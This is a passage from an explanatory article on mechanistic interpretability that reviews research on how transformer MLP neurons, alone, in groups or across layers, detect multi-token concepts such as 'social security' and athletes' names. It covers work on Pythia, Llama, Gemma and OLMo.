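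Training rewards the SAE for copying $x$ accurately and penalizes it for using many hidden units at once. This is meant to make each hidden unit correspond to one feature. The SAE usually has more hidden units than $x$ has dimensions, so it can give overlapping features separate units.

If neurons are a poor unit, explaining a behaviour should take many more neurons than SAE features. Arora, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), using subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the units by their estimated effect on this preference, and 40 other pairs for testing. They kept only the top-ranked units active, set all the others to their average activation, and measured how much of the preference survived.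 They also did the reverse, setting only the top-ranked units to their average, to check that the preference disappeared.

About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect result on both tests, roughly the same as the number of SAE features needed. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, and the count of 200 includes a neuron twice if it is used at two token positions. Neurons had done worse in earlier comparisons for two reasons. The first is that earlier work had often used the coordinates of the vector that the MLP layer writes to the residual stream, and explanations that use those coordinates need about 100 times as many units as ones that use neuron activations. The second is that the usual method of ranking units was noisy, and a better method closed the remaining gap. Neurons were also competitive with SAE features in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2.

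A second experiment used questions with an intermediate step, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. On this example, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with a sizeable effect in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer as expected. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

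This is good evidence that researchers shouldn't dismiss neurons as a unit of analysis, but it doesn't test how a model joins tokens. The first task is about grammatical number, and the second is about facts that connect one place to another. Neither compares a multi-token concept with its parts. A set of 200 neurons is also very different from one neuron. The group for Dallas contains only two neurons, but one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, so neither is specific to Dallas.

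*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a standard set of benchmarks for SAEs. In one test, the researchers trained probes on a small number of units from a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The probes were 87.6% accurate with neurons and 87.9% accurate with SAE features. But they were also 83.7% accurate with neurons from a model with random weights. Because the test barely distinguishes a trained model from an untrained one, the similar scores for neurons and SAE features are weak evidence that neurons represent concepts.

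### More pairs than neurons

The most obvious objection to the one-neuron view is that there are too many concepts for each to have its own neuron. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, has six layers of 2,048 neurons, or about 12,000 in total. There are 2.5 billion possible pairs of tokens, or about 200,000 per neuron. The model that Geva and colleagues studied has a vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens and only 65,536 neurons, too few for each token to have its own, let alone each pair.

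Most pairs of tokens are meaningless, so the shortage of neurons is smaller than the number of pairs suggests. If one pair in 10,000 formed a concept, which is only a guess, there would be 250,000 concepts, or about 20 for each neuron in the smallest Pythia model. The largest Pythia model that Gurnee and colleagues studied has enough neurons to represent each of these concepts with its own, but this would take up nearly half of them, and the model also needs neurons for longer names and everything else it does.

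The counting objection therefore rules out a separate neuron for every concept, at least in small models, but not for each of the few thousand most common ones. If a model has too few neurons for every concept, the phrases that come up often would presumably get their own, and the 200 subjects that Yona and colleagues chose were all popular. The specialized neurons in the larger OPT models are also consistent with common concepts having their own neurons. Less common concepts would have to share neurons.

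### Why two names can't share a simple neuron

Sharing runs into a second objection, which follows from the additive score in the previous section. Suppose that a neuron is meant to detect basketball players and must fire on both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. Its score for a name is one number per token plus a constant, so exchanging the surnames leaves the total unchanged, just as it does for a linear readout:

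$$s(\text{Michael Jordan}) + s(\text{Tim Duncan}) = s(\text{Michael Duncan}) + s(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

If both real names score above some threshold $\theta$, the left side is greater than $2\theta$. The right side is then also greater than $2\theta$, so at least one of its two terms must be greater than $\theta$. A neuron that passes its threshold on both real names must therefore pass it on at least one swapped pair.

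Raising the threshold doesn't help. The higher of the two swapped scores is at least the average of the two real scores, so it is at least as high as the lower real score. Any threshold that excludes both swapped pairs therefore also excludes at least one of the real players. Different weights can exclude one swapped pair, but the other still gets through. If "Michael" and "Duncan" each add 2, "Tim" and "Jordan" each add 0, and the bias is −1, both real names score 1 and Tim Jordan scores −1, but Michael Duncan scores 3.

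The problem gets worse with more names. If $n$ players have no first names or surnames in common, the argument applies to every pair of them, so the neuron must fire on at least $n(n-1)/2$ swapped names. That is 45 false alarms for 10 players and 4,950 for 100.

These false alarms matter only if the swapped names appear in text. Many never will, so training puts little pressure on the model to avoid them. The argument also assumes that the neuron's input is a plain sum of the two tokens. Under that assumption, the argument holds for ReLU and for positive activations under GELU, but it may fail once an earlier MLP layer has begun to combine the tokens. For instance, the baseball neuron that the Google DeepMind team found is in layer 5, so its input contains more than the plain sum.

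This objection doesn't apply to a neuron that detects only Michael Jordan, because there is no second name to swap with. But then the model needs a separate neuron for each name, so the counting objection applies again. For neurons that apply ReLU or GELU to the plain sum, the one-neuron view therefore implies either far too many neurons or many false alarms.

### Neurons that multiply two scores

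Most current models use a different kind of neuron, to which the swapped-pair argument doesn't apply. As Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, explain, Llama, OLMo and Gemma all use gated neurons. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights and computes

$$\mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A gated neuron computes two scores from the residual stream, passes the first through Swish, a smooth function similar to ReLU, and multiplies the result by the second. Gemma uses GELU instead of Swish. Each score is still a sum of one number per token, but multiplying two sums produces terms in which a number for the previous token is multiplied by a number for the current one, and these terms depend on the pair.

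A small example with invented numbers shows that this is enough to separate the real names from the swapped ones. In the gate score, "Michael" and "Duncan" each add 2, and "Tim" and "Jordan" each add −1. In the second score, "Michael" and "Duncan" each add −1, and "Tim" and "Jordan" each add 2.

| Name | Gate score | Swish of gate score | Second score | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.73 | −1 + 2 = 1 | +0.73 |
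| Tim Duncan | −1 + 2 = 1 | 0.73 | 2 − 1 = 1 | +0.73 |
| Michael Duncan | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3.93 | −1 − 1 = −2 | −7.86 |
| Tim Jordan | −1 − 1 = −2 | −0.24 | 2 + 2 = 4 | −0.95 |

The rule from the previous argument still holds for both scores. The gate scores of the real names add up to 2, and so do those of the swapped names. But for each swapped name the two scores have opposite signs, so their product is negative.

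A negative activation still affects the output. If the neuron's output vector represents basketball, "Michael Duncan" makes the neuron subtract about ten times as much of that vector as "Michael Jordan" makes it add. Different weights reduce this side effect. If "Tim" and "Jordan" each add 1 to the second score and "Michael" and "Duncan" add 0, Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan still give 0.73, but Michael Duncan gives 0 and Tim Jordan about −0.48.

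In principle, the same trick works for any number of players, as long as no two share a name. Each player gets a number from 1 to $n$, and both scores start at 1. The first name of player $i$ adds $i$ to the gate score and subtracts $i$ from the second score, and the surname does the reverse. For a real player, these contributions cancel, so both scores are 1 and the activation is 0.73. If the first name belongs to player $i$ and the surname to a different player $j$, the scores are $1 + (i - j)$ and $1 - (i - j)$. One is positive and the other is zero or negative, so the activation is never positive for a swapped name. With 100 players, however, the most extreme activation is about −9,800, compared with 0.73 for a real name, and a useful neuron could hardly work like that. Real players also share first names, which would force several of them to have the same number.

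This arithmetic shows only what a gated neuron can do, but there is some evidence that the signs of the two scores matter in trained models. Gerstner and Schütze looked at a neuron in the last layer of OLMo 7B whose output raises the probability of "again". They could connect its activations to "again" only when both scores were negative, which happened about 17% of the time. In those cases it often fired on "once", as in "once again". But this neuron helps the model predict the second word of a phrase, whereas a detokenizing neuron would have to recognize the phrase after both words have appeared.

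*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) reports that in all 12 models it covers, a large proportion of neurons write to a direction similar to one they read. In the early and middle layers, most of these neurons strengthen the direction they detect. A neuron that built a new representation out of two tokens would be more likely to write to a direction that wasn't in its input. Many neurons in the layers where detokenization takes place therefore seem to amplify information already in the residual stream, but plenty of others could be combining tokens.

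## The view that a group of neurons encodes the concept together

If concepts have to share neurons, one neuron's activation isn't enough to tell which of its concepts is present. On the group view, several neurons in the same layer encode the concept together. Each fires on "social security" and on many other things, but the other things differ from neuron to neuron, so only "social security" makes all of them fire at once.

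### Three shared neurons

An invented example shows how this works. Each of three neurons, A, B and C, has a short list of previous tokens and a short list of current tokens:

| Neuron | Previous tokens | Current tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | "social", "prime" | "security", "factors" |
| B | "social", "hot" | "security", "dog" |
| C | "social", "magnetic" | "security", "field" |

Each token on the neuron's lists adds 0.5 to its score, and the bias is −0.5. With ReLU, the neuron outputs 0.5 if both tokens are on its lists and 0 otherwise.

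| Input | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "prime factors" | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "social factors" | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "hot dog" | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "magnetic security" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "airport security" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each neuron alone is a poor detector. Neuron A responds to "prime factors" as strongly as to "social security", and it also fires on "social factors" and "prime security", since a neuron that adds up its inputs can't avoid responding to swapped pairs. But the three neurons' errors differ. Their activations add up to 1.5 for "social security" and at most 0.5 for every other pair, so a neuron in a later layer that sums them with a bias of −1 would respond only to "social security".

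These three neurons can't identify "prime factors", because A's output is the same for all four pairings of its tokens. That phrase needs more neurons, say D and E, which also have "prime" and "factors" on their lists but not "social" or "security". D and E can each help identify other phrases too. Each phrase takes three neurons instead of the one that the one-neuron view requires, so sharing saves neurons only if each neuron helps identify more than three phrases.

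Sharing neurons also adds weaker signals for other phrases, which later layers have to ignore. Suppose each neuron's output vector is the sum of one direction for each phrase it helps encode. After "social security", the residual stream then receives the "social security" direction at strength 1.5, plus the directions for "prime factors", "hot dog" and "magnetic field" at strength 0.5 each.

### Compound words in Pythia

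In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues found groups much like this one in the Pythia models. They used sparse probes, which can use only a small number of neurons, $k$. A probe with access to a whole layer can construct a property that the model never computes. A sparse probe is less able to do this, and it shows which neurons carry the information.

Choosing the neurons is difficult because a layer of 2,048 neurons contains about 1.4 billion sets of three. The team compared several methods, including one whose choice can be proved optimal when $k$ is small. A much simpler method, which ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between examples with and without the property, did almost as well. Averaged over all the models and properties in this comparison, the best single neuron reached an F1 score of about 0.83, where 1 is perfect, and the best eight reached about 0.90. Eight neurons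 picked at random reached 0.76, so a decent score from a handful of neurons is weak evidence that the model uses them for that property.

For the compound words, the team took the thousand most common two-word sequences in a large collection of text and kept those in which neither word predicts the other with a probability of 0.3 or more. From these they picked by hand 21 phrases whose meaning differs clearly from that of the separate words, such as "social security", "prime factors", "credit card" and "blood pressure". For each phrase they collected 2,000 short passages that end in the phrase, 4,000 that end in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that end in its second word preceded by a different word. A neuron that responds to "security" regardless of the word before it does badly at detecting "social security" in these passages, because it also fires on "airport security".

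For each of the 21 compounds, the team found many single neurons that separated the phrase almost perfectly from these near misses. This is weaker support for the one-neuron view than it appears, because the same neurons fire on a huge variety of unrelated token sequences in ordinary text. The team most closely examined 70M.L1.N111, neuron 111 in layer 1 of the 70-million-parameter model, which responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Its strongest activations give a misleading picture of what it responds to, since 16 of the top 20 across 10 billion tokens of training text were on the "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe".

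The compound-word neurons also had higher recall than precision. They missed few occurrences of their phrase but fired on other text too, as expected of a shared neuron.

The team then took three neurons from one layer that all respond to "social security". Each mostly stays inactive when only one of the two words is present, but also fires on other inputs, sometimes more strongly than on "social security". The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed. They made similar plots for all 21 compounds in layers 1 to 3 of the one-billion-parameter model.

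A comparison with random directions partly addresses the concern that, among thousands of neurons, some set of three would separate almost anything. The team multiplied a layer's activations by a random matrix, which turns each neuron into a random mixture of neurons, and looked for the mixtures that best predicted a compound. In the early layers of the one-billion-parameter model, the top 50 neurons did better than the top 50 mixtures. The information therefore lines up with individual neurons to some extent, which would be surprising if the model had simply spread each phrase across the layer. Usually between one and five neurons stood out, but the rest of the top 50 also scored well. Probes improved as the team let them use more neurons, until extra neurons made no difference. The team suggests that this point may indicate how many neurons take part, and that the number may be well above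 the minimum needed to separate the phrase.

Compound words needed about the same number of neurons in small models as in large ones. This result is weak evidence for or against the idea that a model with forty times as many neurons could give common phrases their own. A sparse probe might pick up such neurons, but single neurons already scored so well against the near misses that larger models had little room to improve.

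The evidence has two larger gaps. First, the researchers chose to add up the three activations, and the experiment doesn't show that any later layer does the same. Second, 21 phrases is far fewer than the thousands of neurons in a layer, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that showing superposition conclusively would require identifying more features than neurons. They observed directly that the neurons are polysemantic and that a few of them together pick out a phrase. They infer superposition from the number of phrases, names and facts that a model can evidently recognize.

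### Why token pairs are easy to superpose

Token pairs are unusually well suited to sharing neurons because only one pair can end at a given position. For example, if the last two tokens are "social security", they can't also be "prime factors".

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two problems that can arise when two features have overlapping directions. In alternating interference, only one feature is present, and the model has to avoid treating it as a weak version of the other. A threshold solves this, since the false signal is weaker than a real one. In simultaneous interference, both features are present, and the model has to distinguish this case from one feature at unusual strength. This is much harder for a neuron with a single threshold, because medium and high signals should both count as "present" while a low one should not.

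Two pairs never end at the same position, so pairs cause only alternating interference. Rarity has a similar effect for features that can occur together. If each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other, the benefit of representing it and the harm from alternating interference are both proportional to $p$. The harm from simultaneous interference is proportional to $p^2$, so it is negligible by comparison when $p$ is small.

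A pair of tokens is also either present or absent, so there is a clear gap between the weakest activation when the phrase is present and the strongest when it is absent. Whether a text is in French, by contrast, may depend on many small pieces of evidence, so the model may treat it as a matter of degree. Weak evidence for French would then be hard to tell apart from interference by another feature. This may be why the same team found neurons in the middle layers that seem to be devoted to French or to Go code, while phrases in the early layers share neurons.

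The exclusion holds only among sequences of the same length. "York Times" and "New York Times" end at the same token, and a pair of tokens can occur together with any feature of the wider text. A layer that handles all of these will still have some interference between features that are active at the same time.

### More phrases than neurons

A rough calculation shows how much a layer could gain by sharing. Give each phrase $k$ neurons and let each neuron serve $m$ phrases. A layer with $N$ neurons then covers

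$$C = \frac{N m}{k}$$

phrases. Suppose that no two phrases have a word in common or share more than one neuron. A wrong pair can then activate at most one of the $k$ neurons that belong to a phrase. If each neuron outputs 1 when it fires, the average over the phrase's neurons is 1 for the phrase itself and at most $1/k$ for anything else. Keeping the overlap this small is easy, because 2,048 neurons contain almost 700,000 sets of three in which no two sets share more than one neuron.

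The residual stream sets a tighter limit. The input weights of a neuron that serves $m$ phrases are the sum of $m$ previous-token directions and $m$ token-identity directions. If these are random vectors of length 1 in a stream with $d$ dimensions, the dot product of any two is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. Each of the two tokens in the input meets $2m$ directions in the weights, so the neuron's score has a random error of about

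$$\sigma \approx \sqrt{\frac{4m}{d}}$$

A phrase scores 1 higher than a pair that shares only one word with the neuron's lists, so $\sigma$ has to be well below 1. The MLP layers in Pythia have $N = 4d$ neurons. Solving for $m$ and putting the result into the first formula gives

$$C \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d^2}{k}$$

With three neurons per phrase and an error of 0.2, the smallest and largest Pythia models that Gurnee's team studied come out as follows.

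| | 70 million parameters | 6.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the stream | 512 | 4,096 |
| Neurons per layer | 2,048 | 16,384 |
| Phrases per neuron | about 5 | about 41 |
| Phrases per layer | about 3,500 | about 224,000 |

When phrases share neurons, a layer can encode fewer than two phrases per neuron in the small model and almost 14 in the large one. A single layer of the large model could hold most of the 250,000 concepts that would exist if one token pair in 10,000 were meaningful. A layer's capacity grows with the square of the stream's width, while its number of neurons grows only in proportion to the width.

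These figures are probably too generous. Real token vectors aren't random, and words with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, so a neuron that responds to "social" will respond a little to "societal". Many words also belong to several phrases. If "social" and "security" each appear on the lists of a dozen neurons, wrong pairs will sometimes activate two of a phrase's three neurons instead of one. The stream also contains other information, which adds to the error. Finally, the calculation shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

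The calculation also depends on sparsity. If $s$ phrases could be present at the same position, an absent phrase could receive up to $s/k$ from their neurons, which is certain to stay below 1 only if $s$ is smaller than $k$. The random error also grows by a factor of $\sqrt{s}$. For token pairs, $s$ is 1, so two or three neurons per phrase can be enough. Features that often occur together would need larger groups.

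### A fingerprint in the weights

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of superposition in the weights themselves. They started from an idealised case in which $n$ phrases, only one of them present at a time, have to fit into a stream with just two dimensions. They place the phrases at equal distances around a circle of radius $\alpha$, and each phrase has a neuron whose input weights are that phrase's own vector. When phrase $i$ is present, the score of the neuron for phrase $j$ is

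$$\alpha^2 \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi (i-j)}{n}\right) + b$$

The right neuron should output 1 and all the others 0. The neighbours on the circle are the hardest to silence, because their vectors are closest to the one that is present. With ReLU, it is enough to bring the neighbours' score down to exactly 0, which gives

$$\alpha^2\left(1 - \cos\frac{2\pi}{n}\right) = 1, \qquad b = -\alpha^2 \cos\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

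The weight vectors have length 1.2 and the bias is −0.45 for five phrases, compared with a length of 22.5 and a bias of about −506 for 100 phrases. As more phrases share the same space, the neurons have to magnify small differences between them and then subtract nearly all of the result. Large input weights together with strongly negative biases should therefore be a sign of superposition.

The team multiplied the length of the input weights by the bias for every neuron in all seven models. The early layers differed sharply from the others in the predicted direction. The team concluded that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest, which fits the idea that detokenization happens early.

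This is weaker support for the group view than it seems. The idealised case has one neuron for every phrase, so the stream is crowded but the layer of neurons is not. The team points this out and calls the result suggestive. They expect that neurons which share phrases would need the same kind of weights to clean up interference, and that a crowded stream goes along with crowded neurons, but they add that something else could explain the pattern. A dedicated "social security" neuron would also need a negative bias, like the AND gate, and might well need large weights too if it read from a crowded stream. The large weights and negative bias therefore suggest that early neurons are sharp detectors that read from a crowded stream, but they don't show whether each phrase has one detector or several.

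### Superposition or composition

When it takes several neurons to predict the property a researcher is looking for, the property may be in superposition, or it may be a combination of features that each have their own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues call the second case composition. For instance, the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed for subject-verb agreement may each do a different, clear job.

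One of their examples is being an athlete. They found separate neurons for several sports, and a probe that combines these neurons can detect athletes even if the model has no general athlete feature. In this case the property is a union of simpler ones. Checking which neurons activate together reveals this, because a baseball player activates the baseball neuron but not the other sports neurons, whereas neurons that jointly encode one feature should activate together.

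The test fails when the property is an intersection of simpler ones. A model could represent a living female soccer player with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer. All three would fire together on such a player, just as three neurons in superposition would. In both cases, a probe with one neuron would do badly and a probe with three would do well.

The same doubt applies to "social security". One of the three neurons might fire on government programmes, another on retirement and pensions, and the third on any phrase that ends in "security". Their sum would then pick out "social security" very well, even though no group of neurons was encoding the phrase as such. A union is less likely, because each of the three neurons responds to most occurrences of "social security".

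The best evidence against an intersection is the other text that activates the neurons. If each neuron represented a simpler feature, the inputs that activate it should have something in common. "Prime factors", "International Coven" and German words for beauty don't seem to. They could share a hidden property, but it would have to be a strange one. Superposition is therefore the more plausible explanation for early neurons in Pythia, though the evidence comes from lists of activating text, not from intervening on the three neurons. The team also assumed that all the neurons in a group are in the same layer. They think models almost certainly use both superposition and composition across several layers, but left that for later work.

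### Groups of neurons and parts of neurons

If the group view is right, a single neuron is an awkward unit of analysis, because it encodes only part of a concept and helps encode more than one. Two more recent methods are designed to find better units, one by grouping neurons and the other by splitting them.

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, search for neurons that are active together. They record the activations of one MLP layer in a matrix $A$, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token of text, and approximate it as a product:

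$$A \approx Z Y, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, defined as a weighted group of neurons, and $Y$ gives the strength of each feature at each token. The strengths can't be negative, so features can only add to one another. The method keeps only the top 1% of neurons in each feature, which is about 140 in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger group than the three neurons in Pythia.

To check the features, the researchers had a language model describe each one from the text that activates it most, then write five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. Across layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, more than 75% of the features matched the fitting sentences better than the neutral ones. This test is easy to pass, since a useless feature would do so about half the time. A more convincing causal test amplified a feature while the model continued the words "I think that".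 This steered the text towards the feature's concept more successfully than amplifying features from sparse autoencoders did. However, the researchers struggled to train their own autoencoders on the same small dataset, and they believe more tuning could improve them.

In GPT-2 Small, the features for the seven days of the week share a core of neurons, and each day also has some neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the shared neurons raised the scores of all seven days by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's score by between 0.5 and 4.5, and lowered the scores of the other days in 40 of 42 cases. This looks more like composition than superposition, with some neurons representing "day of the week" and others representing which day. Shared neurons can therefore mean very different things, depending on whether the concepts are related.

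The method has shown little about multi-token concepts so far. Shafran and colleagues trained it on 200 generated sentences about 20 concepts and evaluated at most 400 features per layer, far fewer than the phrases a model must recognize. Comparing sentences that fit a concept with neutral ones also doesn't test whether a feature needs both words of a phrase. A feature that responded to "security" alone would easily pass as a "social security" feature. The negative examples that Gurnee's team used would make a better test, and they could also be used with the factorization.

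*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents ROTATE, a method that instead splits single neurons, using the model's weights and no text. Multiplying a neuron's weight vector by the matrix that the model uses to score output tokens gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. For most neurons, these numbers are hard to interpret. ROTATE searches for a nearby vector that gives a few tokens extreme values and the rest values close to zero. It measures this with kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a few extreme outliers. After finding such a vector, called a vocabulary channel, it masks the tokens with extreme values and searches again, 50 times in all.

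One neuron in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B has separate channels for forms of "ride", for "platform" and for "school". This looks like the mixture that made 70M.L1.N111 hard to interpret, but in a newer model with gated neurons.

The researchers tested 100 neurons in each of two layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, in the instruction-tuned versions.

| Test | ROTATE | Sparse autoencoders | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
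| Share of channels whose description predicts what activates the neuron | 46–71% | 33–49% | 17–25% |
| How often a judge matches an activating text to the right channel out of five | 49–60% | 36–49% | 20% |

They also removed single channels from a neuron's input weights. This brought the neuron's activation close to zero on texts that matched the channel and left it almost unchanged on others. On the output side, removing a channel made its tokens 87% to 90% less frequent in text decoded from the neuron's output vector, while removing a different channel made them slightly more frequent. A polysemantic neuron's functions therefore seem at least partly separable. Researchers might be able to test the group view by removing only the "social security" part of each neuron in a group and checking whether the model still recognizes the phrase. Ablating whole neurons would also damage their other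 functions.

Channels consist of single tokens, though, which is a problem for phrases. Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that the method finds only features that line up with the vocabulary. The current token's direction may well line up in early layers, especially in Gemma, which uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them at the output. But the previous token's direction has passed through an attention head's matrices, so it need not resemble any entry in the vocabulary. A neuron that detects "social security" could then show a clear channel for "security" and nothing recognizable for "social". Multiplying the neuron's input weights by the head's matrices before comparing them with the vocabulary would give the contribution $a(\text{previous})$ of every possible previous token.

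## The view that several layers build the concept in turn

Each MLP layer receives what earlier layers have written to the residual stream, so later neurons may work mostly on what earlier neurons have computed. No single layer would then build a concept such as "social security" alone. On the group view, by contrast, the neurons that encode the concept all read the two tokens directly, and a later layer only adds up their outputs.

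Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in December 2023 on the athlete task in Pythia 2.8B. They had already reduced the task to MLP layers 2 to 6, which have about 50,000 neurons in total. The input to these layers is the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector, and a linear probe can read the sport from the residual stream after the last of them. The team wanted to explain, neuron by neuron, how the model gets from the sum to the sport.

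### Two hypotheses about the five layers

The simpler hypothesis, single-step detokenization, is the group view applied to facts. Each neuron responds to many athletes, and each athlete activates many neurons. A neuron that serves Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan computes

$$(\text{Michael or Tim}) \text{ and } (\text{Jordan or Duncan})$$

so it also fires on the swapped pairs. When it fires, it adds facts about both players to the stream. The other neurons that respond to Michael Jordan serve different sets of athletes, so the facts about Jordan add up while the facts about everyone else stay weak.

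If this is right, every important neuron reads the two tokens from the sum and writes facts directly to the output. The five layers give the model more neurons but no extra steps, so one wide layer could replace them. The same neurons should also matter for every fact about an athlete, because the model has to recognize the same name whichever fact it needs.

The other hypothesis is hash and lookup. In computing, a hash function turns an input into a code that looks random, so even similar inputs get unrelated codes. The early MLPs would do something like this to names, turning the sum into a vector nearly at right angles to the vector for any other name, including names that share a token with it. Later MLPs would then look up facts from these vectors.

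To see why hashing would help, suppose a lookup neuron should fire on Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, and its input weights are the sum of the two players' vectors. Each token's vector has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. An ideal hash gives each full name its own vector of length 1, at right angles to the vectors of all other names.

| Name | Score from the plain sum | Score after an ideal hash |
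|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 2 | 1 |
| Tim Duncan | 2 | 1 |
| Michael Duncan | 2 | 0 |
| Tim Jordan | 2 | 0 |
| Michael Smith | 1 | 0 |

No threshold on the plain sum can separate the real players from the swapped names, but after hashing, any threshold between 0 and 1 can. The neuron could then respond to every basketball player represented in the model.

The team considered the lookup harder than the hashing, because the lookup is where the model has to store the facts. Hashing only has to scramble the input, which even an MLP with random weights should do decently. Pure hashing should therefore work equally well on famous names and on names the model has never seen, and the hashed vectors should contain no information about sport. Different facts could also rely on different neurons. One might fire on basketball players and another on anyone who plays for a Chicago team.

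The team deliberately stated both hypotheses in a strong form, so that experiments could refute them. They didn't expect either to be exactly true.

### Whether later layers depend on earlier ones

If single-step detokenization is correct, MLPs 2 to 6 work in parallel, and cutting the connections between them should do no harm. For each pair of layers, the Google DeepMind team replaced the earlier MLP's output with its average, but only in the input to the later MLP. The rest of the model still received the real output, so any damage had to come from the lost connection.

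Cutting connections significantly reduced performance, especially when the connections came from MLP 2. The model's prediction error changed more than its accuracy did. This is normal when many components contribute to an answer, because losing one connection often makes the right answer less likely but still leaves it as the model's top prediction.

The hypothesis could still be true if MLP 2 does the same thing to every name, such as doubling the surname's vector, and the later layers have adapted to this. Replacing MLP 2's output with an average would then disturb the later layers even though MLP 2 had not combined any tokens. The experiment therefore rules out only the simplest version of single-step detokenization.

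The next test was whether the same neurons matter for every fact about an athlete. It was hard to collect other facts for many athletes, so the team used nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan:

- his sport, his league and his shirt number
- the state where he went to college
- the year he entered the NBA draft and a year he played at the Olympics
- the team he played for and the team he owned
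- the film he starred in

They ablated the neurons in MLPs 2 to 6 one at a time at the "Jordan" token and recorded how much the probability of each correct answer changed. For each pair of facts, they then calculated how well a neuron's effect on one fact predicted its effect on the other.

The correlations were very low, except for a moderate one between the draft year, 1984, and the Olympic year, 1992, perhaps because both answers are years. These low correlations are hard to reconcile with neurons that detect Michael Jordan and output all the facts the model has stored about him. Each such neuron could output at most some of the facts.

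These results come from only one athlete, and ablating single neurons can mislead if other neurons make up for the loss. By contrast, when Yona and colleagues suppressed the Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, the model lost most of its recall about him at once. They used a different model and a much harsher intervention, so the two results don't contradict each other, but models may not all keep their facts about a person in separate neurons.

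### How much of the joining the last neurons do

Cutting connections shows that later layers use the output of earlier ones, but not what they use it for. The team therefore measured where the model joins the two tokens, using the non-linear excess, the measure of how closely a neuron approximates an AND. Let $A$ mean that the previous token is "Michael" and $B$ that the current token is "Jordan", and let $E$ be the average activation in each case. The non-linear excess is

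$$E(A \text{ and } B) - E(\text{not } A \text{ and } B) - E(A \text{ and not } B) + E(\text{neither})$$

| Type of unit | Both | Only "Jordan" | Only "Michael" | Neither | Non-linear excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 |
| Linear | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |

The last term corrects for the neuron's usual level of activity. If the neuron's activation is higher by the same amount in all four cases, the extra amount cancels out.

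The same formula also works for the neuron's input score, before the activation function. If a neuron reads only the plain sum, its input score is one number per token plus a constant, so the excess is exactly zero. If the excess is positive, an earlier layer must have joined the tokens. For instance, a neuron whose input score has an excess of 0.8 and whose activation has an excess of 1 has added only 0.2 itself, and mostly passes on an AND that other neurons computed.

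For each athlete, the team calculated the four averages from all combinations of about 100 first names and 100 surnames. One combination was the athlete's own name, about 100 shared only the first name, about 100 shared only the surname, and about 10,000 shared neither. The team kept the neurons whose excess increased across the activation function, multiplied each increase by the neuron's direct effect on the sport probe, and added up the results. The sum was the part of the AND that these neurons computed themselves, which the team compared with the total excess that reached the probe.

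Under single-step detokenization, the two should be about equal, but the median ratio was about 23%. So for a typical athlete, the neurons that write directly to the probe do less than a quarter of the joining, and earlier MLPs have already done most of it. This is the best evidence for the several-layer view because it shows that the earlier layers pass on a combination of the tokens, not merely a modified copy of each.

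The exact figure is less certain than the conclusion. The method takes differences of differences of differences, and the team made many subjective choices about which neurons to keep and how to combine them, although other choices gave similar results. For example, the team counted a negative excess in the input score as zero, which could miss neurons that use the part of GELU that dips below zero. Such a neuron would have a slightly negative activation for Michael Smith and Keith Jordan and an activation of zero for Michael Jordan. Allowing for these neurons still left the ratio far from 100%.

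### Looking for a hashing stage

These experiments count against single-step detokenization, but they don't show that the earlier layers hash. If the early layers only hashed, a probe for sport should score about 33% on their output, which is chance for three sports. Accuracy should then rise sharply where the lookup begins. The team trained a probe on the stream after each layer, using 80% of the two-token names for training and the rest for testing, and repeated this with ten random splits because there were few names.

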